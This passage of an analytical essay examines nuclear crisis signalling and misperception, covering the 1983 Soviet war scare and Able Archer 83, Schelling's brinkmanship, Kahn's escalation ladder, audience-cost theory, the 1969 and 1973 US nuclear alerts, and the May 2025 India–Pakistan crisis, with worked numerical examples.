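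Overall strength is also a poor measure of how tempting a nuclear attack would be, because the attacker has to worry about the weapons that survive, and a country with a weak economy can still have plenty of them. The Advisory Board thought a model like this would have shown Soviet forces delivering only about a quarter of the 6,100 warheads they needed after a surprise attack. A military planner would see that as a disaster, but it is still about 1,500 nuclear warheads. Marshal Nikolai Ogarkov, chief of the Soviet General Staff, wrote in September 1983 that only "suicides" would gamble on striking first.

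Soviet leaders may have trusted the model more than it deserved. Almost all of them had trained as engineers, and the Advisory Board suspected that a seemingly scientific number would appeal to them. The leaders also remembered Germany's surprise attack on the Soviet Union in 1941.

As part of its search for warning signs, KGB headquarters sent its London office seven immediate tasks and thirteen longer-term ones in February 1983. They included checking stocks at blood banks and watching the heads of churches and banks. *The War Scare That Wasn't*, Miles's study based on East European archives, lists other proposed signs: unusually full car parks, officials abruptly leaving dinners, museums packing up their collections, and the mass slaughter of livestock. Jones judges many of the London tasks very poor indicators, though he thinks that watching missile depots and communications might have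 revealed real preparations.

A long list of weak indicators will nearly always show something. The final version, which the Warsaw Pact services did not settle until 1986, had 292 items. If each had a 1% chance of appearing in any given month for an innocent reason, and they were independent of each other, an observer would see about three a month. There would be a 95% chance of seeing at least one. (The 1% is only an illustration.)

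Moscow's reporting rules made this worse. Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who was secretly working for the British, said that KGB offices abroad had to report alarming information even when they did not believe it. An officer might pass on a rumour only because headquarters had asked for rumours. Headquarters then received what looked like a sign of attack, without the officer's doubts, and had a reason to ask for more. RYaN had been created out of fear of an attack, and in this way it could produce reports that seemed to confirm that fear.

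How far this happened in practice is disputed. Miles argues that RYaN was still a research project in 1983. A month before the NATO exercise that supposedly set it off, Vladimir Kryuchkov, the head of KGB foreign intelligence, told East German colleagues that "the central and fundamental decisions have yet to be taken". Markus Wolf, the East German spy chief, considered RYaN a waste of time. Miles's account is hard to reconcile with a model that had been running since 1979. Perhaps the KGB had a working model of relative strength but had not finished its system for analysing warning signs.

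### Able Archer 83

NATO held the Able Archer 83 exercise from 7 to 11 November 1983. Headquarters staff practised requesting and passing on permission to use nuclear weapons. In the script, a thinly disguised Warsaw Pact called "Orange" invaded western Europe and used chemical weapons. NATO responded with nuclear strikes on Orange's satellite countries, but Orange kept advancing, and NATO struck again on the last morning.

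Soviet intelligence watched Able Archer every year, but the 1983 exercise had some new features. NATO was testing new procedures for releasing nuclear weapons. The script also moved forces from normal readiness through each stage of alert, whereas earlier scripts had kept them on general alert throughout. The Advisory Board heard that some American aircraft had taxied out of their hangars with realistic dummy warheads. Jones adds that Able Archer was the climax of a larger series of exercises in which 19,000 American soldiers flew to Europe under radio silence. Staff also referred several times to B-52 flights as "strikes", which eavesdroppers might have taken to mean nuclear strikes. However, NATO's own historical summary, which Jones reproduces, records less nuclear play than in previous years.

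Miles, citing an October 1989 interview with McFarlane, writes that the White House kept Reagan and other senior figures out of Able Archer to show Moscow that it was only a rehearsal. But McFarlane told the Advisory Board, which did its research at about the same time, that he could not remember hearing anything about the exercise.

The Soviet reaction was unusually strong. According to the Advisory Board, air units stopped all flights except intelligence missions from 4 to 10 November, probably to have as many aircraft as possible ready for combat. Helicopters moved nuclear weapons from storage to the units that would use them. Some forces stood at 30 minutes' readiness around the clock, with targets assigned. Signals intelligence showed that the Soviet 4th Air Army's alert included "preparations for immediate use of nuclear weapons", according to the National Security Archive.

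Slate's *Apocalypse Averted* (2021) reports that Soviet crews loaded nuclear bombs onto aircraft. Miles (2021), in *The Mythical War Scare of 1983*, replies that the evidence is incomplete. The passage people usually cite describes aircraft on alert carrying electronic jamming pods, which does not prove that they also carried live nuclear weapons.

### Perroots's choice

The head of intelligence for the US Air Force in Europe, Leonard Perroots, noticed the unusual activity and told his commander, General Billy Minter. According to Slate, the normal response would have been a similar American move, if only to show the Soviets that someone was watching. Minter asked whether to raise the alert level of his real forces. Perroots replied that they should watch carefully, but that there was "insufficient evidence" to raise it. He said the Soviets were probably reacting to Able Archer.

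The Advisory Board called this decision "fortuitous, if ill-informed". Nobody had briefed officers like Perroots on the possible change in Soviet thinking, and American intelligence did not have a full picture of the alert until after the exercise. According to *The 1983 War Scare Declassified and For Real* (Jones, Blanton and Harper, 2015), the Defense Intelligence Agency took a week to report that the flights had stopped. Perroots later became convinced that war had been close, and his January 1989 letter led to the Advisory Board's inquiry. Miles argues that Perroots changed his mind because of Gordievsky's story, not because of any new information about what Soviet forces had done.

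Users of the KGB's model treated growing American strength as a reason to expect an attack, while Perroots saw Soviet forces preparing for war and did not conclude that they meant to start one. He considered that the Soviets might be responding to what his own side had done, an explanation that the assumption behind the model left out. This is not a fair comparison between a computer and a person, because the model tracked the balance of power over years and Perroots was judging a few days of activity.

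He could have been wrong. If the Soviet Union had been about to attack, his advice would have left American aircraft less ready, and one good outcome does not show when an officer's instinct deserves trust. But his choice was reversible. Minter could still raise the alert an hour later if more evidence arrived. If he had raised it immediately, Soviet observers would have seen American aircraft preparing for war in the middle of a nuclear exercise, and lowering the alert afterward would not have undone that.

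### Was the war scare real?

The Advisory Board saw signs of fear in many of the same facts that Miles and the May 1984 American estimate treated as more or less routine.

| What happened | As a sign of fear | As routine |
|---|---|---|
| Soviet air units went on alert | Some measures had previously appeared only in real crises | Each side often answered the other's big exercises with moves of its own |
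| Most other forces did not | Moscow wanted to be ready without provoking the attack it feared | A government expecting war would have mobilised far more |
| Units stopped flying for a week | They were keeping aircraft ready for combat | The week included a national holiday |
| The alert ended | Forces were back to normal by 11 November, when the exercise finished | Miles dates the end to 9 November, just as the simulated nuclear phase began |

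The last row matters because Miles has a good argument if his date is right. Anyone who believed the exercise was cover for a nuclear attack would be unlikely to relax at the most dangerous moment.

Other evidence also suggests that Soviet fear was real. Soviet commanders ordered many of the preparations in secret, which makes little sense if the purpose was to intimidate NATO. Soviet aircraft flew more than 36 intelligence missions around the exercise, significantly more than in earlier years. According to Gordievsky, Moscow sent KGB offices an urgent telegram on 8 or 9 November about an alert at American bases. A Czechoslovak intelligence officer separately told the CIA that his KGB counterparts were obsessed with the parallel between 1983 and 1941. *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure* (Burr and Savranskaya, 2009) presents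 a 1995 study for the Pentagon which found that American analysts had understated Soviet fears of a first strike.

The argument that Soviet leaders did not expect an attack during Able Archer relies mostly on sources from the Soviet side. East German military intelligence knew the exercise's script in advance and reported that its nuclear phase did not reflect NATO's actual view of the international situation. East Germany's best spy at NATO saw no preparations for war. A Soviet general said that his colleagues listened to NATO's nuclear communications and believed they would recognise a real order to fire. Miles notes that the Politburo held an emergency meeting after Soviet forces shot down a Korean airliner in September, but discussed only domestic business at its first meeting after Able Archer. In late September the General Staff had accepted Petrov's dismissal of a satellite alarm,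 which Miles takes as evidence that it was not expecting an attack. Nobody has found the telegram that Gordievsky described.

These sources have gaps too. Most of the relevant Russian archives are closed, and Moscow may not have told its allies what it feared. Former Soviet officials who say they never heard of Able Archer may have known it by another name. Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev, a senior member of the General Staff in 1983, did not remember "Able Archer", but told an interviewer that the most dangerous NATO exercises were Autumn Forge and Reforger, the larger manoeuvres around it. But he also dismissed Gordievsky's claims and said nobody had considered war imminent.

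Soviet leaders probably feared that the United States was gaining the ability to strike first. Even Miles's documents show that Warsaw Pact planners worried about this, though as a danger for the years ahead. Some Soviet commanders may well have suspected that Able Archer was hiding preparations for an attack, since their own war plans used exercises as cover, but the evidence is mixed. The popular claim that Moscow came close to launching a nuclear war that week has much weaker support. No document or witness describes Soviet leaders discussing whether to strike.

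### Understanding fear without sharing it

The Advisory Board mainly criticised the method behind the 1984 estimates, which had settled on one explanation, that Soviet talk of war was propaganda, and then explained away whatever did not fit. The Board wanted analysts to set out several explanations and weigh each by how likely it was and by how much harm would follow from wrongly rejecting it. As examples, it suggested that Soviet leaders might be spreading propaganda to stop the new missiles, exaggerating the threat because of a power struggle at home, or genuinely afraid of an American attack.

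Suppose an analyst thinks there is a one in five chance that the fear is genuine. Treating it as genuine is still the better policy if wrongly dismissing it would do more than four times as much harm as wrongly believing it. The Advisory Board thought the difference in harm was very large, because ignoring a real fear could lead the United States into provocative exercises, while believing a false one was unlikely to bring war closer. But its list left out a fourth possibility, that the Soviet Union was planning an attack for reasons of its own. Restraint could be disastrous in that case, so an analyst also has to estimate how likely such an attack is.

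Empathy in this sense means working out what an opponent is afraid of and how one's own actions look to someone with that fear. It does not require sympathy for the opponent's aims. An American analyst could detest Soviet rule in eastern Europe and still predict that a nuclear exercise that followed a huge airlift of troops would alarm Soviet officers. Kennedy similarly tried to see Khrushchev's position during the Cuban Missile Crisis.

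Reading an opponent's intentions depends partly on ordinary record-keeping. To tell whether the Soviets were reacting to American moves, analysts needed both sides' activities on one timeline, but many officials told the Advisory Board that they could not match secret American operations with Soviet responses. Analysts can also ask how a frightened government would act differently from a bluffing one. A bluffing government wants others to see its preparations, so the secrecy of the Soviet measures is evidence against a bluff. That evidence does not rule out a planned attack, which would also begin in secret.

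A government can be afraid and exploit that fear at the same time. In August 1983, Andropov told the Politburo to use every available means, including propaganda, to obstruct the new American missiles, but he may also have feared them. In March 1984, Reagan asked his ambassador in Moscow whether Soviet leaders really feared the United States or were just "huffing and puffing". Jones concludes that both were true.

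A week after Able Archer ended, Reagan wrote in his diary that the Soviets were so "paranoid about being attacked" that, "without being in any way soft on them", the United States ought to tell them it had no intention of attacking. But the Soviets could not have relied on that assurance alone, because a government planning a surprise attack would say the same thing.

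## Threats and signals in a nuclear crisis

Threats have the same weakness as reassurances, because a government that was bluffing would make them too. They are especially hard to believe when the opponent also has nuclear weapons. Suppose a country promises to answer an invasion of its ally with a nuclear strike. After the invasion, the country's leaders must choose between losing the ally and losing their own cities, and the invader can guess that they would give up the ally. In 1954 the United States announced a policy of "massive retaliation", which threatened general nuclear war over even minor attacks on its allies. Reiter (2025), in *Tied Hands and the Search for Credibility*, recounts the objection that such a policy would force Washington to choose between suicide and surrender.

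### The threat that leaves something to chance

The economist Thomas Schelling thought a government could get round this problem by threatening a risk of war instead of war itself. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960, Schelling (1980) gave the example of two people in a rowing boat. If one threatens to tip the boat over and drown them both unless the other rows, the other won't believe him. But if he starts rocking the boat, it may tip over whether he wants it to or not, so the other has a reason to row.

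In a nuclear crisis, a government can raise the risk of war by taking a step that could escalate beyond its control, such as sending troops into a disputed area. Neither side wants a nuclear war, but a false alarm, a panicking officer or a misunderstood move could start one. Kennedy's naval quarantine of Cuba in 1962 is the usual example of such a step.

Even a small risk of nuclear war can be enough to make a leader give in, because the war would be so bad. Suppose a leader values keeping the stake at 1, conceding it at 0 and nuclear war at minus 100, and that holding out will keep the stake unless war breaks out. If the risk of war is *p*, holding out is worth (1 − *p*) − 100*p* on average, which is better than conceding only while *p* is below 1/101, or just under 1%. An opponent who values the stake at 3 and the other outcomes the same should hold out until the risk reaches about 2.9%.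 If events push the risk to 2%, the first leader should give in and the second should not. Schelling defined brinkmanship as the deliberate creation of such a risk, and on this reasoning the side that cares more about the stake should win.

A partial risk of war is also easier to impose than certain war. Schelling pointed out that if a government threatens a one-in-twenty chance of war and the opponent ignores it, the government still has nineteen-to-one odds of escaping war. With the values above, however, even a one-in-twenty risk would be far too dangerous for either side. The risk also accumulates over time, from 1% in the first week to about 10% after ten weeks and 41% after a year if the weekly chance stays the same, so the threat makes sense only if the opponent can comply quickly.

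Time matters most in what Schelling called compellence, which is making an opponent do something rather than deterring him from starting something. A government can deter by waiting for the other side to move, but to compel, it usually has to start the dangerous activity itself and keep it going until the other side complies. Schelling's ideal device was a box containing a roulette wheel that would spin once a day, start a war if the wrong number came up, and keep running until the opponent met the demand. Its owner could not switch it off, a feature it shares with proposals for fully automatic retaliation.

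In a real crisis, the odds of war are not known. Schelling wrote that a government cannot simply announce that it was 2% ready for all-out war yesterday and is 7% ready today. It has to act in ways that leave everyone less sure of keeping control. He described the brink as a curved slope that gets steeper towards the bottom, and said that neither the climber nor the onlookers know exactly how likely a fall is.

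This uncertainty makes the tactic more dangerous than it would be if both sides knew the risk. If the real risk of war is 2% but the opponent thinks it is 0.5%, he will hold out and both sides will face the full 2%. Getting through the crisis won't correct his mistake, because even at 2% they would avoid war 49 times out of 50. Schelling compared this to surviving one round of Russian roulette, which gives nobody a reason to think the game is safe.

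### The escalation ladder

In *On Escalation* (1965), the strategist Herman Kahn described the escalation of a crisis as a ladder of 44 rungs, from an "ostensible crisis", in which the two sides trade hints and gestures, to "spasm" war, in which they fire everything they have. Between some rungs he marked thresholds that both sides would notice crossing, such as the first use of a nuclear weapon. Leaders can use its terms to choose a response that is stronger than the last one but still leaves stronger options available. The ladder works best if both sides agree on the order of the rungs and can tell which one they are on.

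Schelling's slope has no level places where leaders can safely stop. Scott Sagan, who studies nuclear accidents, compared the two views of escalation to a staircase, which leaders climb by choice, and an escalator, which carries them up once they step on. On the ladder, a limited battle is worth fighting for what it can win. For Schelling, it also raises the chance of a much larger war, so even a force too weak to win might deter an attack.

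Kennedy's instructions to NATO's commander during the Berlin crisis of 1961 drew on both ideas. According to *The Psychology of Nuclear Brinkmanship* (Pauly and McDermott, 2023), the instructions included "selective nuclear attacks" to demonstrate the will to use nuclear weapons, which would be a rung on Kahn's ladder. But Kennedy also acknowledged that the allies would only partly control the timing and scale of nuclear use, and that such steps might provoke an unrestrained pre-emptive attack.

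### Sinking costs and tying hands

A threat can also be convincing because a bluffer would lose too much by making it. Fearon (1997), in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, distinguished two kinds of costly signal. A government **sinks costs** when it spends resources at the start that it cannot recover whatever happens next, for instance by mobilising troops. It **ties its hands** when it arranges to suffer a loss only if it fails to carry out its threat. The usual example is a public threat that would embarrass a leader who backed down. Fearon called the loss from backing down an audience cost.

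Suppose a leader who has no intention of fighting makes a public threat over a stake worth 10. There is a 0.6 probability that the other side gives way, so his expected gain is 6. There is a 0.4 probability that it stands firm and he has to back down, in which case he loses *c*. Bluffing is worthwhile only if 0.4*c* is less than 6, so *c* must be below 15. If voters would punish him by 20 for backing down, he does better to keep quiet. A leader who really would fight never expects to back down, so the penalty does not deter him from making the threat, and an opponent therefore has reason to believe it.

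That result depends on how often the other side gives way. If threats become more believable and succeed with probability 0.8, bluffing is worthwhile until the penalty for being caught reaches 40. At a probability of 0.9, the threshold rises to 90. So the more readily opponents believe public threats, the heavier the penalty needed to deter bluffing. The same calculation would apply to a language model that bluffs in a simulated crisis, if it had anything comparable to lose.

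Sunk costs work differently, because the spending is evidence of how much a government values the stake. In the same example, a government would not spend 7 on mobilising troops just for a 0.6 chance of winning a stake it valued at 10, but it might if it valued the stake at 20.

Military moves usually combine both kinds of signal. Sending troops to a border costs money and also improves the sender's chances in a war, which makes fighting more attractive. Slantchev's *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises* (2005) modelled this combination and found that bluffing became possible again. Quek's *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* added two more types of cost and tested all four in experiments. All four could make a signal more credible when the cost was high. Only "reducible" costs, which the sender pays at the start but may partly recover later, could do so when the cost was low.

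### What if the two sides can split the difference?

In Fearon's model, one side wins the whole stake. Most disputes are over things governments can divide, such as territory, and Tarar and Leventoğlu (2008) show in *Bargaining and Signaling in International Crises* that this changes the effect of a public threat.

In a simple example, two governments dispute land worth 100. One would give up as much as 60 to avoid war. Its opponent is either weak, and would accept 30, or strong, and would fight for anything less than 45. If a strong leader publicly commits himself to getting 55, he makes it painful to accept less and so improves his bargaining position. But a weak leader would also like 55, so he has reason to make the same commitment. The strong leader can distinguish himself only by demanding more than 60, which the other government would rather fight than give. The other government then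 knows that he is strong, but the two still go to war.

A more modest commitment may prevent war for a different reason. Without one, the first government might offer 30, gambling that the opponent is weak, instead of making the safe offer of 45. If both types of opponent commit to accepting no less than 40, the gamble saves only 5 instead of 15 and may no longer be worth the risk of war. The opponent could therefore get a better offer even though its threat doesn't reveal which type it is.

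A demanding public is not always an advantage. *Audience Costs and Reputation in Crisis Bargaining* (Özyurt, 2014) models a contest between two leaders, each of whom might be too stubborn ever to quit. The leader who is less sensitive to audience costs quits at a higher rate, so if he stays in, his opponent becomes convinced more quickly that he is stubborn. This advantage can outweigh the one his opponent gets from larger audience costs when the prize is small compared with the cost of war, or when both sides start with strong reputations for resolve.

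### Do audience costs operate in real crises?

In *The Cost of Empty Threats*, Snyder and Borghard (2011) looked for audience costs in crises since 1945 and found hardly any. Leaders seldom made threats clear enough for anyone to hold them to. They warned of "grave consequences" but left the time, place and nature of the response open, so they could usually find an excuse for doing less. Snyder and Borghard cite an earlier study of twentieth-century crises, by Glenn Snyder and Paul Diesing, which found no case in which a threat created a commitment that the government did not already have.

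Voters also seemed to care more about the policy than about whether a leader had kept his word. Snyder and Borghard found no case in which a public that opposed a confrontation punished its leader for failing to carry out a threat. Where audience costs did appear, the public already wanted a hard line, and it is hard to tell whether such voters would be angry about the broken promise or about the retreat. Authoritarian governments that were threatened did not seem to reason about democratic voters as the theory predicts.

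Survey experiments find that people disapprove of leaders who make empty threats. The theory also partly explains why punished bluffs are scarce, because a leader who expects a heavy punishment will not bluff. But it does not explain why leaders who meant what they said were so vague. If tying one's hands is such a good way to be believed, resolute leaders should do it often, yet Snyder and Borghard found that they almost always tried to stay flexible. Reiter offers the simple reason that the more firmly a leader commits himself, the harder it is to stay out of a war he turns out not to want. That is a very serious risk to take in a nuclear crisis in order to be believed.

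### October 1969: the secret alert

Richard Nixon wanted North Vietnam to make concessions at the Paris peace talks. According to his chief of staff, H. R. Haldeman, Nixon called his approach the "Madman theory" and wanted North Vietnam's leaders to believe that he was obsessed with communism, had his hand on the nuclear button, and might do anything when angry. In a 1972 record published by the National Security Archive (2023), Nixon's national security adviser, Henry Kissinger, told a defence official that the strategy was to make the other side "think we might be 'crazy'".

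In October 1969 Nixon ordered a worldwide alert, officially called the Joint Chiefs of Staff Readiness Test. As part of it, 18 B-52 bombers carrying thermonuclear weapons flew towards Soviet airspace, turned away and circled nearby. According to the National Security Archive's *Nixon's Nuclear Ploy* (2002), the measures were meant to be detectable but not alarming to Soviet leaders. The commanders who carried them out did not know their purpose. Sagan and Suri (2003), in *The Madman Nuclear Alert*, conclude that Nixon meant to show Moscow and Hanoi he would do whatever was necessary to end the Vietnam War.

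The Federation of American Scientists' *Purpose of 1969 Nuclear Alert Remains a Mystery* (2011) reports that the State Department's historians found no definitive explanation for the alert in the classified record. Some have suggested that Nixon was trying to discourage a Soviet attack on China. Soviet officers watching the bombers on radar had little chance of working out the alert's purpose if historians with access to the American files cannot.

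The signal also changed as orders passed down the chain of command. Sagan and Suri found that officers fought some of Nixon's orders, ignored others and carried out some more vigorously than he had asked, often to suit their own organisations. The details that a Soviet analyst might have studied for clues to Nixon's intentions therefore partly reflected the habits of the US military.

Nixon's attempt to look unpredictable did not impress North Vietnam. Nguyen Co Thach, a senior North Vietnamese diplomat, later said that his side could see what Nixon was trying to do, but could also see American troops going home, which meant that Nixon's stick was getting "smaller and smaller". Anatoly Dobrynin, the Soviet ambassador in Washington, took Nixon's behaviour as a sign that he was not a strong leader.

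Both theories help explain the failure. Nixon kept the alert secret from the American public, so voters could not punish him for doing nothing afterwards. The flights cost little compared with a war. They did create some danger. One base used untrained crews to load the bombers, and two B-52s flew so close together that a classified report called the operation unsafe. But Moscow had no obvious way of knowing about the near miss, so it was unlikely to push Soviet leaders to concede.

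Pauly and McDermott describe another problem with pretending to be mad. Hanoi had to believe that Nixon might attack if it refused his terms but would hold back if it accepted them. If he was truly out of control, giving in would not make anyone safer.

### October 1973: DEFCON 3

The 1973 alert was a response to a message from the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev. Egypt and Israel were still fighting despite a ceasefire, and Israeli troops had surrounded an Egyptian army. On 24 October, Brezhnev proposed that the two superpowers send forces together to enforce the ceasefire, and warned that the Soviet Union might otherwise consider acting alone. Kissinger and other senior officials met at the White House that night without Nixon. They raised American forces to DEFCON 3, the middle of five levels of readiness, and put an airborne division on alert.

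This was a clearer signal than the one in 1969. It came within hours of the Soviet letter and concerned a single action, sending troops to Egypt, that Moscow had not yet taken. It aimed to deter, which is generally easier than the compellence Nixon had attempted against Hanoi. The alert was public by morning, but Nixon was in the middle of the Watergate scandal, and reporters asked Kissinger whether the alert had been raised for domestic reasons.

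Soviet troops stayed out, and Moscow accepted a United Nations force with no superpower contingents, but the alert may not have been the reason. Victor Israelyan, a Soviet diplomat who attended Politburo meetings during the war, later wrote that the leadership had not been planning to intervene and that the American reaction puzzled and angered it. In his account, some members wanted to mobilise in return, but Brezhnev chose not to respond. If Israelyan is right, there was little for the alert to deter, and the crisis stayed contained partly because of Brezhnev's choice.

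Moscow also used emotion as a signal. Pauly and McDermott note that when Kissinger warned that Washington would not accept Soviet troops "in any guise", Dobrynin replied that people in Moscow "have become so angry, they want troops". Kissinger could not easily tell whether Dobrynin was reporting a real mood or using a version of Nixon's tactic.

### May 2025: India and Pakistan

On 22 April 2025 gunmen killed 26 people, most of them tourists, near Pahalgam in Indian-controlled Kashmir. India blamed Pakistan, which denied involvement. On 7 May India struck nine sites that it described as militant camps. It called the attack "focused, measured and non-escalatory" and said it had hit no Pakistani military facilities. In Kahn's terms, India was trying to signal how far up the escalation ladder it had gone.

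Pakistan saw India's attack as a more serious escalation than India did. Some of the targets were in Punjab, the country's political and military heartland, and Pakistan's prime minister called the strikes an act of war. Pakistan shot down Indian aircraft, and the two sides exchanged drone and missile attacks. By 10 May India was hitting Pakistani air bases. One of them, Nur Khan, is in the garrison city of Rawalpindi, close to the headquarters of the organisation that manages Pakistan's nuclear weapons. India had military reasons to strike the base, which transport and refuelling aircraft used, but a Pakistani officer could have taken the strike for the start of an attack on the nuclear command.

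That morning, Pakistan's military announced that the prime minister had called a meeting of the National Command Authority, which controls the nuclear arsenal. The defence minister then said no such meeting had taken place. The announcement required almost no sacrifice and was easy to withdraw, so by Fearon's standards it should have convinced nobody. Two days later Narendra Modi, India's prime minister, said India would not give in to "nuclear blackmail".

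Pakistan may have meant the signal for the United States as well as India. Pauly and McDermott mention a "catalytic" use of nuclear weapons, in which a state signals the risk of escalation to bring in an outside power. On 8 May the American vice-president said the fighting was "none of our business". Two days later American officials were pressing both governments to stop, and President Trump announced a ceasefire. The timing fits a catalytic signal, but the strikes on air bases could have alarmed Washington even without one, and India maintains that the two armies agreed the ceasefire directly.

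The two countries' top military officers still disagreed about the danger at the end of May. India's Anil Chauhan thought there was plenty of room between conventional fighting and nuclear use. His Pakistani counterpart, Sahir Shamshad Mirza, said that neither side had moved towards nuclear weapons this time but that nobody could rule out a miscalculation. If India believes there is more room than Pakistan does, it could take a step in the next crisis that it considers safe and Pakistan does not.

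### Chance events and leaders' self-control

Schelling thought the risk of nuclear war came from things outside the control of whoever makes the threat. Pauly and McDermott object that no accident can start a nuclear war by itself, because even if a weapon went off by mistake, someone would still have to decide to respond. They accept accidents as one source of risk and add two others: leaders who cannot control themselves, and subordinates or enemies whom leaders cannot control. In their view, a threat of nuclear war can be believable even while a leader is still in charge of the weapons, because nobody can be sure what a frightened or humiliated person will do.

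The disagreement is narrower than they suggest, since Schelling's own list of causes includes panic and madness. But they are right that the risk of war is the chance of an incident multiplied by the chance that a leader's response leads to war. If a crisis has a 10% chance of a serious incident, such as the loss of an aircraft, and the leader's response would lead to nuclear war 5% of the time, the overall risk of war is 0.5%, and the leader from the first example should hold out. If anger doubles the 5% to 10%, the overall risk reaches 1% and he should concede, even though incidents are no more likely.

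Experiments give some support to the idea that emotions matter in this way. Angry people tend to take more risks and expect to win, while frightened people are more pessimistic and cautious. The same incident could therefore lead one leader to escalate and another to look for a way out of the crisis. Pauly and McDermott also point to the "illusion of control", the tendency of an organisation's leaders to overestimate their power over events. McDermott (2026) expects AI and hypersonic missiles to worsen these problems by adding to the time pressure.

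Their article sets out a theory but does not test it systematically. Many of its examples come from older wars, including the siege of Tyre and an eighteenth-century massacre at a British fort, where angry men were already armed. The behaviour of soldiers after a siege is weak evidence of how a president would act with advisers in the room. If Israelyan's account is accurate, Brezhnev's colleagues were angry in 1973, but he took no action.

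Reiter doubts that leaders practice brinkmanship. He finds that wars almost never begin inadvertently, especially since 1945, and that states never deliberately create a risk of such a war to gain an advantage. In two datasets on coercion attempts involving nuclear-armed states, he finds no case where brinkmanship succeeded, with the partial exception of the Cuban Missile Crisis. He concludes that crises carry only a trivial risk of accidental war.

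The scarcity of accidental wars of any kind is good evidence for the first part of this argument, that leaders can usually stop. It cannot establish the last part, that the risk of nuclear war is trivial, because the threshold in Schelling's arithmetic is so low. If each of 40 crises had carried a 1% risk of nuclear war, there would still have been a 67% chance that none of them led to one.

Pauly and McDermott recommend that no leader should be able to order a nuclear strike alone, and that governments should use any extra decision time to check and recheck orders. Such rules would make an angry leader less dangerous, but they would also make his threats less frightening, so a government that relied on brinkmanship would lose some bargaining power. The loss might be small, because Nixon had sole authority over the American arsenal and tried hard to seem out of control, and neither Hanoi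 nor Moscow gave him what he wanted.

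## Private messages between leaders

Governments often rely on private messages, as Washington and Moscow did during the Cuban missile crisis, the most dangerous moment of the Cold War. If audience costs make threats believable, leaders should gain little from private threats, because voters never hear them and sending them carries almost no risk. One explanation for their use is that secrecy makes it easier for the other side to give in. Another is that a private threat can still do the sender serious harm, depending on how the other side reacts.

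### Letting the other side give in quietly

The usual audience-cost argument covers only the voters of the leader who makes the threat. In *Efficient Secrecy*, Kurizaki (2007) also included a domestic audience for the leader who receives it. If the threat is public, that leader looks weak when he gives in, and his domestic audience may punish him for it.

Suppose the target would lose 10 by conceding the stake, 30 in a war, and nothing if it refuses and the other side backs down. Under a private threat, it should concede if it thinks the chance that refusing leads to war is above one in three (10/30). If the threat is public and humiliation adds 8 to the loss from conceding, that chance has to exceed 60% (18/30). A private threat would therefore work if the target thought war was 40% likely, while a public one would fail even at 55%. If humiliation added more than 20, the target would refuse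 a public threat even if it were certain that war would follow.

Kurizaki concludes that a private threat of limited credibility can be as compelling as a fully credible public one. His historical example is the dispute over Alaska's border with Canada. President Theodore Roosevelt let British leaders know privately that he would send troops to draw the border himself if a joint tribunal failed to agree. In October 1903 the British judge on the tribunal sided with the Americans. Canadians were furious, but Britain could say that it had accepted a legal ruling.

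In this model, secrecy lowers how believable a threat must be to work, but does not make the threat more believable. A target that was sure the other side was bluffing would still refuse.

### Why a private threat can be believed

In the autumn of 1876 Russia asked Germany what it would do if Russia went to war with Austria-Hungary. Germany replied privately that it could not guarantee its neutrality, and that a lasting weakening of Austria would be against German interests. The reply was mild and Germany gave up nothing by sending it, but from then on Russia expected Germany to support Austria.

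*Diplomatic Calculus in Anarchy* (Trager, 2010) explains why Russia believed Germany's reply. Both governments knew that even a hint of a German threat might push Russia into an alliance with France, Germany's main rival. A German government that cared little about Austria would not have taken that risk. Game theorists would still call the reply a costless signal, because any loss to Germany would come from Russia's reaction and not from sending the message. By this definition, a message that is free to send is costless even if it leads the receiver to take $100 from the sender.

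In the first stage of Trager's model, one state makes a threat or stays silent. The other then decides whether to take the disputed action and whether to prepare for war. Finally, each decides whether to attack. In most earlier models, a threatened state could only give in or stand firm. In Trager's, it can also prepare for war, and once prepared it may attack even if the threat was a bluff.

These numbers are made up, but they follow the structure of the model. Total victory is worth 1 to the threatening state, the status quo 0.8, and the situation after the disputed action 0.5. The threatening state has an 80% chance of winning a war against an unprepared opponent and a 30% chance against a prepared one. War subtracts 0.2 from the value of the outcome for a resolute state and 1.2 for an irresolute one.

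| Threatening state | Opponent gives in | No threat, and opponent acts unprepared | Opponent defies the threat, prepares and attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resolute | 0.8 | 0.6, by going to war | 0.1 |
| Irresolute | 0.8 | 0.5, by accepting the loss | −0.9 |

A resolute state gains from making a threat if the opponent is more than 71% likely to give in, while an irresolute state gains only if that likelihood is above 82%. Between those figures, only a resolute state would make the threat, so the opponent has good reason to believe it, but above 82% an irresolute state would make it too.

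Below 71%, even the resolute state does better to keep quiet and attack an unprepared opponent. Some of those opponents would have given in if they had known an attack was coming. Trager considers this a separate route to war, in which a state that is willing to fight hides its resolve so that the other side does not prepare. In most signalling models, by contrast, weak states imitate strong ones.

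The model also shows why being believed can be dangerous. Japan took the American demands of November 1941 seriously and attacked Pearl Harbor. Kennedy saw a similar danger during the Cuban Missile Crisis, because if he threatened to destroy the Soviet missiles in four days, Moscow might threaten to act in three.

### What moved the White House over Berlin

*The Credibility of Public and Private Signals* (Katagiri and Min, 2018) compares public and private Soviet statements using more than 18,000 declassified documents from the Berlin crisis of 1958 to 1963, when Khrushchev was trying to force the Western powers out of West Berlin. According to Min's summary of the project, the private statements came from State Department files and the public ones from a US service that monitored foreign broadcasts. White House papers showed what American leaders thought of Soviet intentions. Katagiri and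 Min used machine learning to turn the texts into weekly measures of how resolute the Soviets sounded and how resolute the White House believed they were. They compiled a list of costly Soviet actions by hand from *The New York Times*.

Actions influenced the White House most, followed by private statements and then public ones. Min notes that most research on costly signals would have put public statements first and private ones last. He attributes this difference to officials being overloaded. Governments make many public statements for different audiences, so the important ones are easily lost or misread. Private messages are rarer and more precise, and the recipient knows they are meant for him.

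The study is better evidence about whether private messages persuade than about whether they are honest, because it measured changes in what Americans believed. Khrushchev set deadlines over Berlin that he later let pass. White House staff also read and quoted State Department cables, which could make private statements look more influential than they were. The study covered only one crisis, from one government's side, and leaders who knew each other less well might have drawn different conclusions from the same messages.

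A survey experiment, by contrast, found that both kinds of threat made a country seem more resolute, but public threats had a slightly larger effect. In *Audience Costs and the Credibility of Public versus Private Threats* (2024), 1,203 Americans judged how likely countries were to stand firm in crises whose details varied. The advantage of public threats depended on domestic politics, as audience-cost theory predicts.

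The two results are compatible because each survey participant read a short description in which the threat was impossible to miss, while an official in 1961 had to pick it out from many speeches and broadcasts. A public threat may be a little more convincing to people who notice it, but less likely to be noticed.

### Cuba: two letters and too many messengers

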